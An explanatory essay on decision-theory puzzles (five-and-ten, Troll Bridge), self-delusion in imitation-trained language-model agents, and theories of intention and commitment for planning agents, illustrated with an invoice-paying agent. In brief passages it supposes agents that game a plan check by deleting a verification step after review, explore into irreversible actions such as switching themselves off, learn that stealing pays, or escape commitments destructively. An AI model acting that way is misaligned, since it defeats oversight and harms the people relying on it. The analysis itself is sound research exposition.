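Slepnev had already published a repair, based on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. With one, an agent can learn whether a proof exists without searching for it. Slepnev's agent follows three rules:

1. If the formal system proves that you do not take some action, take that action at once.
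2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves will follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Researchers call the first rule "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Suppose the system proved that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing. From the text of *U* alone, the system also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10. Since the agent can't get both, the system has proved that the agent does not take the ten. The chicken rule then makes the agent take it, so the system has proved something false. If the system proves only truths, the spurious proof therefore can't exist. The agent is left with the correct payoffs and takes the ten. It never has to use the chicken rule, because having the rule in its program is enough to prevent the proof.

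*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that can edit its program would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over neatly to an agent that uses probabilities, either. The natural version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitely small value.

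Even so, Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this type can guarantee the best result only if, for every action, they look for the highest imaginable payoff first. The proof assumes that the agents know the order in which they look for payoffs and have an oracle to tell them what is provable. This search order is another form of the chicken rule. If the system could prove that the agent doesn't take an action, it could also prove that the action brings the highest payoff, since anything follows from a false "if". The agent would then take the action and contradict the proof. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version of updateless decision theory that works this way, going through the outcomes from best to worst and taking the first action that provably leads to one.

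The protection has gaps. Soares and Fallenstein use the same procedure to evaluate a program that always outputs "low", where the options "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. Because the program provably never outputs "medium", the procedure can prove that "medium" would bring 3 and recommend it. The proof doesn't affect the program's output, so nothing contradicts it. Garrabrant describes another gap in the online discussion. The rule assumes a system that draws every conclusion its theorems allow, which no real prover with limited time does. Such a prover might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" but miss "I take 5", and the spurious argument could then go through.

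*Troll Bridge* describes a problem that even agents that avoid spurious counterfactuals get wrong. Crossing a bridge yields a payoff of 10, unless arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case it yields −10. Staying put yields 0. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields 10, and the two proofs together imply that it does not cross. But the system can also prove that it does cross, by following the program, so arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff really is −10. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make the claim true, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent therefore stays put and gets 0 instead of 10.

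### Uncertainty and random exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that these puzzles persist even when an agent is uncertain about itself. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run the whole argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty also distorts the agent's picture of actions it rarely takes. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it predicts damaged circuits and their consequences, so it keeps going left without having learned anything about the right path.

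Random exploration fixes this by making the agent act at random with some small probability ε, at times it cannot predict. The agent then sometimes takes the ten, sees that it gets 10, and corrects its expectation. This works well in games that an agent can replay many times. Outside such games, exploration means actually executing actions, and Garrabrant notes that an agent without a reset button will sooner or later explore something irreversible, such as switching itself off. A payment agent that tried random transfers would lose money on most of them.

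An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A theft that happens by chance once in a thousand shifts might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent would learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if the agent's policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this in its program and never hire it.

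A commenter suggested giving the agent a chance of exploring that is smaller than any positive number, so that it never explores but can't be certain of its own action. Garrabrant replied with an example of twins who run the same program and both get nothing unless they choose the same bill. Even if each twin refuses to draw conclusions about itself, it can still prove by Löb's theorem that the *other* twin takes the $5 bill, and then it has to match. So blocking proofs about the agent isn't enough if something else in the world runs the same program.

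### Why people take the ten

Another commenter, Konstantin Surkov, objected that people also reason about their own actions, yet take the ten without difficulty. Demski replied that people may well have absurd beliefs too. Someone who knows they will take the ten and tries to imagine taking the five might conclude "I'd have to be blind". That belief is harmless because it is about the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so it keeps the agent from taking that option and finding out that the belief is wrong.

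This explains why the human error is harmless, but not how people avoid harmful errors. Ian Televan, a commenter, came closer to explaining that when he described deciding by not noticing that one of the imagined futures was impossible. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, but said the hard part is specifying the selective blindness so that it reliably gives good results. Surkov's objection is good evidence that a solution exists, but Surkov doesn't explain how to program one.

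For many tasks, engineers can copy the human method. A chess program evaluates a queen move by applying it to a model of the board and assessing the resulting position, without predicting whether it would choose that move. Demski accepts that an agent has no five-and-ten problem if it ignores its own source code and reasons only about its environment. The difficulty returns when the environment contains copies of the agent or people who can predict it.

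### Self-delusion in models that imitate experts

Language-model agents can make a related error, even though they don't search for proofs about their own code. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. To turn such a model into an agent, developers train it on records of what experts did and saw, then have it perform the actions it predicts an expert would take. The error arises when the experts knew something that the records leave out.

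In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The prize's location is θ, the box someone opens is *a*, and the contents they see are *o*. An expert who has heard where the prize is demonstrates the game many times. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had heard. The expert never errs in the original version, but here we assume they pick the right box 90% of the time.

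When the model watches an expert reach for box 1, it should become fairly confident that the prize is there. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, so it in effect flips a coin. If it picks box 1, that choice goes into the history, where it looks exactly like an expert's choice, and the model again assigns a probability of 0.9 to the prize being in box 1. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a random choice provides no evidence about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

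The difference comes down to one factor. *Conditioning* on the action means treating it as something the agent observed:

*p*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *p*(θ) *p*(*a* | θ) *p*(*o* | θ, *a*).

*Intervening* means treating it as something the agent brought about, written do(*a*):

*p*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *p*(θ) *p*(*o* | θ, *a*).

The sign ∝ means the values still need scaling to add up to 1. The factor *p*(*a* | θ), how likely the expert is to choose *a* when the prize is at θ, appears only in the first formula. It is informative when an expert acts, but it should drop out when the agent acts without knowing θ. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who sees that a sprinkler has been running can infer something about the season, because the season affects how long sprinklers run, but learns nothing about the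 season by turning the sprinkler on.

Opening the box removes the delusion, since the contents show where the prize is under either formula. But the delusion can cause harm before then. Suppose a company trains its invoice agent on the work of clerks who had seen the supplier's letter, and the letter isn't in the records. The agent has two possible account numbers, picks one at random and writes it into the draft. When it rereads the draft, it is 90% sure of the number and skips the call that would have checked it.

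When results are noisy, the delusion can persist even after many of them. Ortega and colleagues also tried a gambling machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. Their imperfect expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The table gives the results of the two formulas for the agent's first choice in each game.

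| Situation | Belief in the chosen option before choosing | After, by conditioning | After, by intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, box still closed | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Five arms, after a win | 20% | 82% | 43% |
| Five arms, after a loss | 20% | 33% | 8% |

The last row is the most worrying. An agent that conditions on its own choice becomes *more* confident in an arm after losing on it, because the imagined expert's endorsement outweighs the loss. In one simulated run, such an agent pulled the same bad arm nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, whereas an agent that intervened ended up pulling mostly the right arm in all three of its runs. Three runs each are only an illustration, but the same pattern follows from the arithmetic.

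The experts that a language model imitates are the people who wrote its training text, and they often knew things they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually have a reason, so the model treats its guess as well founded and builds on it in later text.

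### Training a model not to learn from its own guesses

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", which changes the histories a model sees in training. At each step the model predicts the expert's action, samples an action from its prediction and performs it. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done, and the training procedure penalises the model by −log *p*(*ā*), where *p*(*ā*) is the probability the model had given to the expert's action *ā*. The history leaves out the expert's action and continues from the model's own. Because the model acted without knowing θ, its actions in these histories provide no new information about θ, and it learns not to treat them as evidence. The model learns to predict observations in the ordinary way, from what actually happened. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model trained like this arrives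 at the intervening formula.

The drawback is that an informed expert has to be available throughout training, because recordings can't replace one. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with box 2 can't fill the gap, because the prize may have been in a different box when it was made. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. A larger model or more recordings would not solve it, because even a perfect predictor of the experts would have the same delusion.

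The problem does not arise if nothing hidden influenced both the experts' actions and their results. For example, if the supplier's letter is in the agent's context, the agent's own choice of account number adds no information, and both formulas give the same prediction. The problem is also negligible when observations soon reveal what the experts knew. It is worst when an agent takes several steps in a row without an informative result.

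### Predicting one's own later moves as someone else's

Douglas and colleagues found a related error in how a model predicts its own future actions. A model trained on many players learns to infer a player's skill from the first move, and to predict later moves from that skill. When the model is the player, that inference can be wrong. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*.

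In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes after, and every other sequence loses. A model learns the game from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Winners are therefore twice as likely to have started with a heart, and a model that imitates them does so two thirds of the time. Yet the model always wins when it starts with a diamond, because every winner who started that way continued with diamonds. It favors the worse opening because random players who started with a diamond usually failed to choose two more. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games when it could win all of them.

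Douglas and colleagues fix this by retraining the model on its own successful games. In the card game, each retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. They prove that repeated retraining approaches an optimal policy in any game with finitely many situations, actions and rounds, provided the original players sometimes tried each action.

Douglas and colleagues also train the model on its own actions to reduce self-delusion, without consulting an expert. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which learns from a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions, but this training differs because it includes the real outcome of each action. In the padlock experiment, experts who knew a 15-switch code demonstrated how to open the lock, but the last five switches changed from game to game and were hidden from the model. The model flipped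 them anyway and predicted success. The experimenters then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, and the measured delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining can stop the model from predicting that the lock will open but can't reveal the hidden part of the code.

The evidence for predictor-policy incoherence is weaker. A small model tried to win at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent and was retrained twice on its own games. Its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. The measured gap between its goal-directed play and its ordinary predictions fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so the incoherence didn't clearly shrink. Douglas and colleagues say their theory predicts a reduction only in the limit. The higher scores could also have come from more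 practice alone.

### Treating the action as an intervention

Intervening works on both problems because it separates the action from what would normally determine it. In the two-box game, it cuts the link from the prize's location to the choice of box, so the choice is no longer evidence about the location. In the five-and-ten problem, it sets the agent's output to 10 and ignores the reasoning that would have produced a 5. The spurious proof's premise that the agent does not take the ten no longer holds, and *U* returns 10. Counterfactual teaching trains a learned model to do the same thing. The chicken rule is more limited because it only keeps the agent from proving what it will do and provides no way to imagine doing something else.

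An agent that reasons by intervening on its own choice can do worse when others can predict it. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. When such an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it holds the copy's choice fixed. Whatever chance *q* it gives the copy of cooperating, it expects 2*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Cooperating is also better against a player that makes the same choice as the agent only 90% of the time, since it brings 1.8 on average and defecting brings 1.2.

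Many decision theorists still defend defection in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Soares and Fallenstein concede that defection is right for someone who can reprogram one of the agents after the copying. They think it is wrong for someone writing the program both will run, and that seems correct.

Going back to conditioning would cause other losses. In one of their examples, an agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher learns whether the scandal is coming and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter if and only if either the scandal is coming or the agent would pay, but not both. An agent that uses conditioning pays, because given the letter, paying implies that there is no scandal. It therefore receives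 the letter and loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, for an expected loss of about $100 million. An agent that uses intervention refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

The blackmailer can also exploit an agent that intervenes. Suppose the blackmailer is a researcher with a virus that would cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that considers only the effects of its action pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have released it against an agent that would refuse. Updateless decision theory recommends a policy of refusing, but to apply the theory in general, the agent needs to know which other processes in the world depend on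 its program, and Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a satisfactory way to formalise this.

The disagreement remains open. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends conditioning with a betting argument. If an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action differ from its expectations conditional on taking it, someone can offer the agent bets that it will accept but that together guarantee a loss. The same essay admits that Troll Bridge is a real problem for agents that condition.

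For an agent that pays invoices, intervening seems the better default, because the supplier's account number doesn't depend on what the agent types and most suppliers can't run a copy of the agent. Predictability matters more for an agent built on a model anyone can download, because a fraudster could try thousands of threats on a private copy and send only the one that worked.

### How far the results apply to deployed agents

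The five-and-ten problem is unlikely to occur in current products, because it needs an agent that chooses by proving theorems about its own program, and some versions need an oracle that nobody can build. Demski and Garrabrant say they study it because it exposes a gap in the theory of what it means to consider an action, not because they expect machines to fail this way. An agent that reasons in words could conceivably make a looser version of the mistake. If its instructions lead it to conclude "I only stop a payment when there is fraud", it might reason that stopping this payment would mean there was fraud, and that since it sees no sign of fraud, it should let the payment through.

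Self-delusion is more relevant to real systems, because the argument applies to any model that learned to predict better-informed people and then acts on its predictions. It is unclear how much self-delusion remains in deployed assistants. Developers train them further on their own outputs, with ratings or test results, and the argument of Douglas and colleagues implies that this should reduce it. But their experiments used very small models and simple games, and they left full-scale language models for later work. Both groups suspect that self-delusion contributes to the way language models elaborate on invented facts, but neither measured how much.

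To apply the intervening formula, a model also has to distinguish its own words from other text. The small open models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often attributed their own words to the user. The software around an agent records each tool call and result separately, so it has this information, but a summary or draft file can omit it. Without it, an account number that the agent guessed and copied into five notes looks like five independent confirmations. Checking the number against the supplier's records is more reliable than asking the model how sure it is, because the model's confidence may come from those same notes.

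## How intentions bind an agent and when they are dropped

The agents in the five-and-ten problem and the two-box game go wrong by treating their own actions as evidence. People usually know what they will do on Thursday because they have decided it, and can plan Friday around that decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this observation in the 1980s. AI researchers then turned his theory into rules for when a program should keep or drop a plan.

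### What an intention adds to a desire

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects attempts by many philosophers to explain intending as a combination of wanting and believing. He points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. Suppose the invoice agent could pay B equally well from either of two company accounts. Picking the first doesn't make the agent prefer it, but from then on the agent keeps €4,000 free in that account and looks up its payment form.

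An intention also guides the agent's further planning. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman says that a partial plan raises the question of how to carry it out and rules out some of the answers. Once the agent has decided to pay B on Thursday, it has to work out how, and it can ignore any method that takes until Monday.

Plans exist to coordinate what an agent does, so they have to fit together. Someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one, but *intending* both would be irrational. Bratman requires that an agent be able to carry out all its intentions together in a world where its beliefs are true. If an agent intends two payments that need the same €4,000, it will fail to make at least one of them.

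Agents often resist reconsidering an intention merely out of habit. This habit can be reasonable because it works well over many cases, even if reconsidering would have changed the plan in a particular case.

### Intending, doing and foreseeing

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka used a thought experiment to ask whether you can intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money arrives in the morning. You can keep it even if you then decide not to drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do it. Kavka concluded that people form intentions for reasons to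 act, and that a reward for merely having the intention is the wrong kind of reason.

David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka in a passage quoted in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2002). He thinks it can be rational to commit yourself to an act that will look worse than the alternative when the time comes, and then to go through with it, provided you end up better off than if you had never made the commitment. If the illness is as bad as losing an amount *c*, someone who commits and drinks the toxin ends up with $1,000,000 − *c*, and someone who never commits gets nothing. Gauthier compares those two figures, while Kavka compares $1,000,000 − *c* with the full million that the person could still have by not drinking.

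Kavka seems right about a person who can reopen the question at any time, but a designer can build an agent that doesn't reopen it. Bratman also distinguishes people from machines. For reflective agents like us, he prefers to judge habits of reconsideration by their long-run results and single decisions by the reasons at the time. He conjectures that judging everything by long-run results may suit the design of artificial planners better. The policy of refusing to pay a blackmailer with a virus has the same structure as the toxin puzzle, since the benefit comes from how others respond to the intention before the agent has to act on it.

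The toxin puzzle also shows a problem with supervising an agent by checking only its plan. A system that checks only whether the plan contains the line "verify B's account number tomorrow" is like the billionaire, who pays for the intention whether or not the action follows. The agent can delete the line after the check and never verify the number.

Bratman's 1987 book uses a second case to distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. One pilot bombs a school in order to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. Another bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will destroy the school next door and kill the same number of children. Both expect the deaths, but only the first pilot has to plan how to bring them about. That pilot has to find out when the children will be in class and reject an otherwise useful troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate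 them. The second pilot does not need to do either.

A reviewer who read only the two pilots' plans would find the killing in only one of them. An invoice agent's plan may likewise list "pay B" but omit that the payment will leave the company unable to cover Friday's wages, because the shortfall isn't a means to anything. Anyone who reviews an agent's plans therefore has to ask separately what side effects the agent expects.

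A reviewer also cannot infer an agent's intentions from the record of what it did. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two difficult video games at once, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. If the player skilfully hits target 1, they hit it intentionally. But if we conclude that they therefore intended to hit target 1, we must conclude the same about target 2, because they were trying just as hard to hit it. The player would then have had two intentions that they knew could not both succeed, yet playing both games was sensible. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally while intending only something related to it, such as to try for each target.

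### Persistent goals

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque gave the persistence of intentions a formal definition. An agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* if it meets three conditions:

1. It has the goal that *p* will be true at some later time.
2. It believes that *p* is not true now.
3. It will not drop the goal before it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

A weaker version ties the goal to a reason *q* and also lets the agent drop the goal when it believes *q* is false. For the payment to B, *q* might be "the company owes B €4,000".

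For Cohen and Levesque, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it, having believed just beforehand that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the agent intends to pay B and a software fault sends the money first, B has the money but the agent has not carried out its intention. Cohen and Levesque build intention out of goals, beliefs and time. Other logics of agency, as *Intention is commitment with expectation* notes, treat it as a basic notion alongside belief.

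The main criticism is that persistence is only part of commitment, and that the release conditions give odd results when a machine follows them literally. Cohen and Levesque illustrate this with a household robot called Willie. The first version agrees to fetch a beer and then decides to do something else. After repairs, it brings the beer even though its owner has said "never mind". After more repairs, it picks up the owner's last bottle and smashes it on the way to the owner, which makes delivery impossible and so releases the robot from its commitment.

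Adding the reason *q* fixes the second robot but not the third, because the definition doesn't limit how a goal becomes impossible. It doesn't limit *q* either, so if *q* is "I still feel like it", the agent can drop the goal whenever it likes. The third condition concerns the future, so an agent that drops its goal tomorrow for no reason did not have a persistent goal today. An inspector therefore can't confirm a persistent goal from the agent's present state alone.

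### Three rules for dropping an intention

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, represent an agent's options as a tree of possible futures that the agent prunes twice. Their example is a politician called Phil, who is sure to keep a seat in the House of Representatives but could run for the Senate or retire. Phil believes all three options are possible, but the tree of goals leaves out retiring because Phil doesn't take it seriously. Phil values a House seat at 200, a Senate seat at 300 and a lost Senate race at 100, so running for the Senate has the higher expected value if the chance of winning is above one half. The tree of intentions keeps only the best of the remaining branches. An option can become an intention only if it is a goal and the agent believes it possible.

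In another paper from the same year, Rao and Georgeff defined three strategies for dropping an intention. A *blind* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved the aim. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes the aim is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention until it believes it has achieved the aim or until the aim is no longer one of its goals.

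Suppose a colleague pays B's invoice by hand on Wednesday evening, and the agent reads this in the ledger on Thursday morning. The agent's next step depends on both the rule and the wording of the intention.

| Strategy | If the intention is "B's invoice is settled" | If the intention is "I send B €4,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Drops it, since the aim is achieved | Pays a second time |
| Single-minded | Drops it, since the aim is achieved | Pays a second time, unless it learns that the bank will block the duplicate |
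| Open-minded | Drops it, since the aim is achieved | Drops it, provided the end of the debt removed the goal |

With the first wording, even the blind agent behaves well. With the second, even a single-minded agent can pay twice, because sending B another €4,000 is still possible. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action resembles the second wording, so it needs the reason *q* to prevent the double payment. A payment agent is therefore safer if it stores the desired outcome and the reason for it, and treats the transfer as one way to achieve that outcome. These measures don't help an agent that doesn't read the ledger, because every rule depends on what the agent believes.

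### The control loop and the filter

A belief-desire-intention program repeats a cycle. In a standard version of it, the program

1. generates options from recent events,
2. deliberates about them,
3. adds the chosen ones to its intentions,
4. executes a step of an intention,
5. reads new events, and
6. drops intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

The agent reads new information and drops dead intentions before it deliberates again, so it executes each step using information from before the deliberation. If it deliberates for two minutes, a colleague can pay invoice B in that time without the agent knowing.

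Deliberation takes time, so the architecture in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) uses an agent's existing plans to limit it. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete those plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world. A *compatibility filter* then compares each option with the agent's plans and passes compatible ones on to deliberation. It normally blocks incompatible options, but an *override* mechanism running alongside the filter can send one on to deliberation if it meets a condition the designer has marked as important. The agent then weighs that option against the plan it conflicts with.

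The invoice agent has €10,000, intends to send €4,000 to B on Thursday, and needs the other €6,000 for wages on Friday. Any further spending before Friday is therefore incompatible with its plans. Bratman and colleagues distinguish five situations, which might look like this:

| New option | Passes the filter? | Triggers the override? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email B a payment notice | Yes | Not needed | The agent deliberates as usual |
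| Hold the payment after a well-founded fraud warning | No | Yes | The agent reconsiders and holds the payment |
| Hold the payment after a baseless fraud warning | No | Yes | The agent reconsiders, keeps its plan and has lost some time |
| Buy €500 of stationery at the usual price | No | No | The agent ignores an option it would have rejected anyway |
| Buy €500 of much-needed parts at a one-day discount | No | No | The agent misses a bargain it would have taken |

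The last row needn't be a mistake, because the time needed to consider every offer could have been worth more than the discount. Reconsidering can be a mistake even when it leads to a better plan, if the improvement is worth less than the time spent thinking.

The filter saves effort only if it is much faster than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking for simple conflicts, such as two actions that overlap in time. They accept that a fast filter may be "leaky" and let some incompatible options through, which wastes time, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones, which can keep the agent from considering a good option.

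Plans should also stay partial. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book *with cash*, but not with a plan to buy a book, which could be paid for by card. An agent that fixes every detail on Monday will find more conflicts by Thursday than one that has only decided to pay B. The agent can leave details open until the plan would fail without them, at which point the means-end reasoner has to fill them in.

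The override is the hardest part to set. If it reacts to everything, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans no longer save it any work. If it reacts to too little, the agent carries on with its plan when something important has changed.

### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a test environment, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), in which a simulated robot moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects keep appearing and disappearing. The experimenter can change how fast the objects come and go and how the robot decides when to deliberate.

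Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They scored each agent by the share of available points it won. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed that a hole had vanished or that a closer one had opened.

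A larger experiment, reported in Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, gave a somewhat different result. The robot had more to reason about because tiles and holes had shapes, with extra points for a match, and it burned fuel faster the more tiles it carried. The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials of 80,000 time steps each.

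The most committed agent beat the least committed one at every rate of change. Its lead was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. The *t*-statistic for the difference, which is higher when chance is a less likely explanation, rose from 1.1 at the slowest setting to 7.0 at a middle one, then fell to 0.7 at the fastest. The difference was statistically significant at every setting except the slowest and the fastest. Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, making an agent more or less committed made no further difference.

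Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, more options appear and the agent has less time to consider them, so it helps to ignore most of them. But the agent also completes fewer of its tasks, so each missed opportunity does more harm. Both agents had time for everything in the slowest worlds and failed at nearly everything in the fastest.

In both experiments, commitment helped when the world changed moderately, but the results differed for fast-changing worlds, probably because thinking took longer in Pollack's version, where the agent had more to weigh up each time. A more important difference for a payment agent is that a wrong decision in Tileworld loses only time and points, while a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Checking the ledger again takes a second, so an agent that is rightly bold while planning should still be cautious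 just before it releases a payment.

Agents that reconsider too readily may finish nothing. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) updates Willie's story with a robot called Bobby. Its owner sends it for beer, the owner's partner meets it on the way and sends it home to clean, and a friend then asks it to clear snow off a car. Bobby puts each new request ahead of the earlier ones, and after several days it has completed none of them.

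### Commitment to a time

The manufacturer fixes Bobby so that it no longer drops tasks, and its owner asks for dinner at seven. The shop closes at five, and Bobby leaves at the last possible moment to keep its schedule free. An open bridge delays it, and it arrives a few minutes after closing. This Bobby had a persistent goal in the sense of Cohen and Levesque, whose definition requires only that the agent keep a goal for *some later time*. A third version can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. It agrees to shop at two, then accepts a three-hour cleaning job at noon. Because it cannot move the shopping to after the cleaning, there is again no dinner.

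As a remedy, van Zee and colleagues define an intention as a pair (*a*, *t*), an action and the time at which the agent will do it. They also distinguish *strong* beliefs from *weak* ones. Strong beliefs are about the world regardless of what the agent does, and include beliefs about which actions are possible. Weak beliefs follow once the agent assumes it will carry out its intentions. For example, the agent has a strong belief that the account holds €10,000 and a weak belief that it will hold €6,000 on Thursday night. If the agent drops the payment, it must also drop the weak belief and any plan that depended on it.

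An agent that intends an action weakly believes that the results will follow. It needn't believe that the preconditions already hold, but it must not believe that they will fail. The invoice agent can therefore intend to pay on Thursday before it knows whether a manager will approve the payment, but it must drop the intention if it learns that the manager won't.

Its intentions must also be *jointly* possible. In the paper's notation, where ◇ means "it is possible that", an agent can believe

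◇ do(*a*)₀ ∧ ◇ do(*b*)₁ ∧ ¬◇ (do(*a*)₀ ∧ do(*b*)₁),

which means that it can do *a* now or *b* next, but not both. An agent that checked its intentions one at a time would accept both.

Checking that intentions are jointly possible can commit an agent to an action it never chose. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, but doesn't have enough money for both. Bobby could rob a bank at time 1, which makes the two intentions jointly possible. If robbery is the only way to fulfil both, the database of beliefs and intentions implies that Bobby will rob the bank, even though Bobby never considered the robbery and would have rejected it. To prevent this, the software should treat any step it derives this way as a proposal and deliberate about it like any other option.

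### Deciding and promising

An agent can drop an intention without telling anyone, but a promise affects what other people expect and do. Bergstra (2013), in *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing*, describes promising as expressing an intention in a way that gives each recipient their own copy. If the agent writes to B, "We will pay you €4,000 on Thursday", B forms an expectation, works out how to check whether the agent has kept its word, checks, adjusts its trust in the agent, and changes its own plans. B might order materials because it expects the money.

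Bergstra argues that a promise to oneself does almost nothing except fix an intention more firmly in memory. A promise to someone else can also imply further promises. Someone who offers to drive a friend to the airport implies that they have a driving licence, and an agent that promises payment implies that it has the money and the authority to send it.

None of Rao and Georgeff's release rules involves another party. An open-minded agent that no longer wants to pay on Thursday drops the intention, but B still has its copy of the promise. The agent therefore needs to record promises separately from intentions, and dropping a promised action should at least trigger a message to the other party, because editing the agent's plan doesn't notify B.

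### What language-model agents have and lack

Agents built on language models have many of the parts of the older architectures, but usually not the rules that connected them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older designs with eight general software frameworks and 42 specialised systems. It grades how fully the newer systems implement each older mechanism, from 0 (only a resemblance) to 4 (a control rule that improves with experience). Commitment to intentions reached 3. Some research prototypes store beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, and some detect when an agent departs from its intended course and intervene.

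Fan and Lan found no general-purpose mechanism that manages an intention throughout its life, including when to continue, suspend, delegate or abandon it, and that lets the agent change its method without silently changing its goal. A field labelled "task" is not enough, because the software must also record why the task is still active and which event would end it. They propose such a record, enforced by a controller outside the language model, but have not tested the proposal. One person graded the mechanisms, and each grade reflects the best example found, so the grades don't measure how common a mechanism is in everyday products.

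The review describes two opposite failures. In *goal drift*, an agent gradually abandons the objective it started with. In *premature commitment*, it settles too early on a course that is internally consistent but wrong. Reminding the agent of its plan more often might reduce goal drift but worsen premature commitment.

Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something later *prospective memory*, as distinct from remembering what happened. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* introduces a system for it called PRO-MEMORY. For each intention, the system stores an objective, any condition for acting on it, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. To add an intention, the system must cite something the agent has observed. Having a tool available, such as one for making payments, doesn't count as evidence that the user wants it used. When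 something relevant happens, the system chooses to act, look for a missing fact or wait, and it separately judges whether somebody has already met the objective or withdrawn it.

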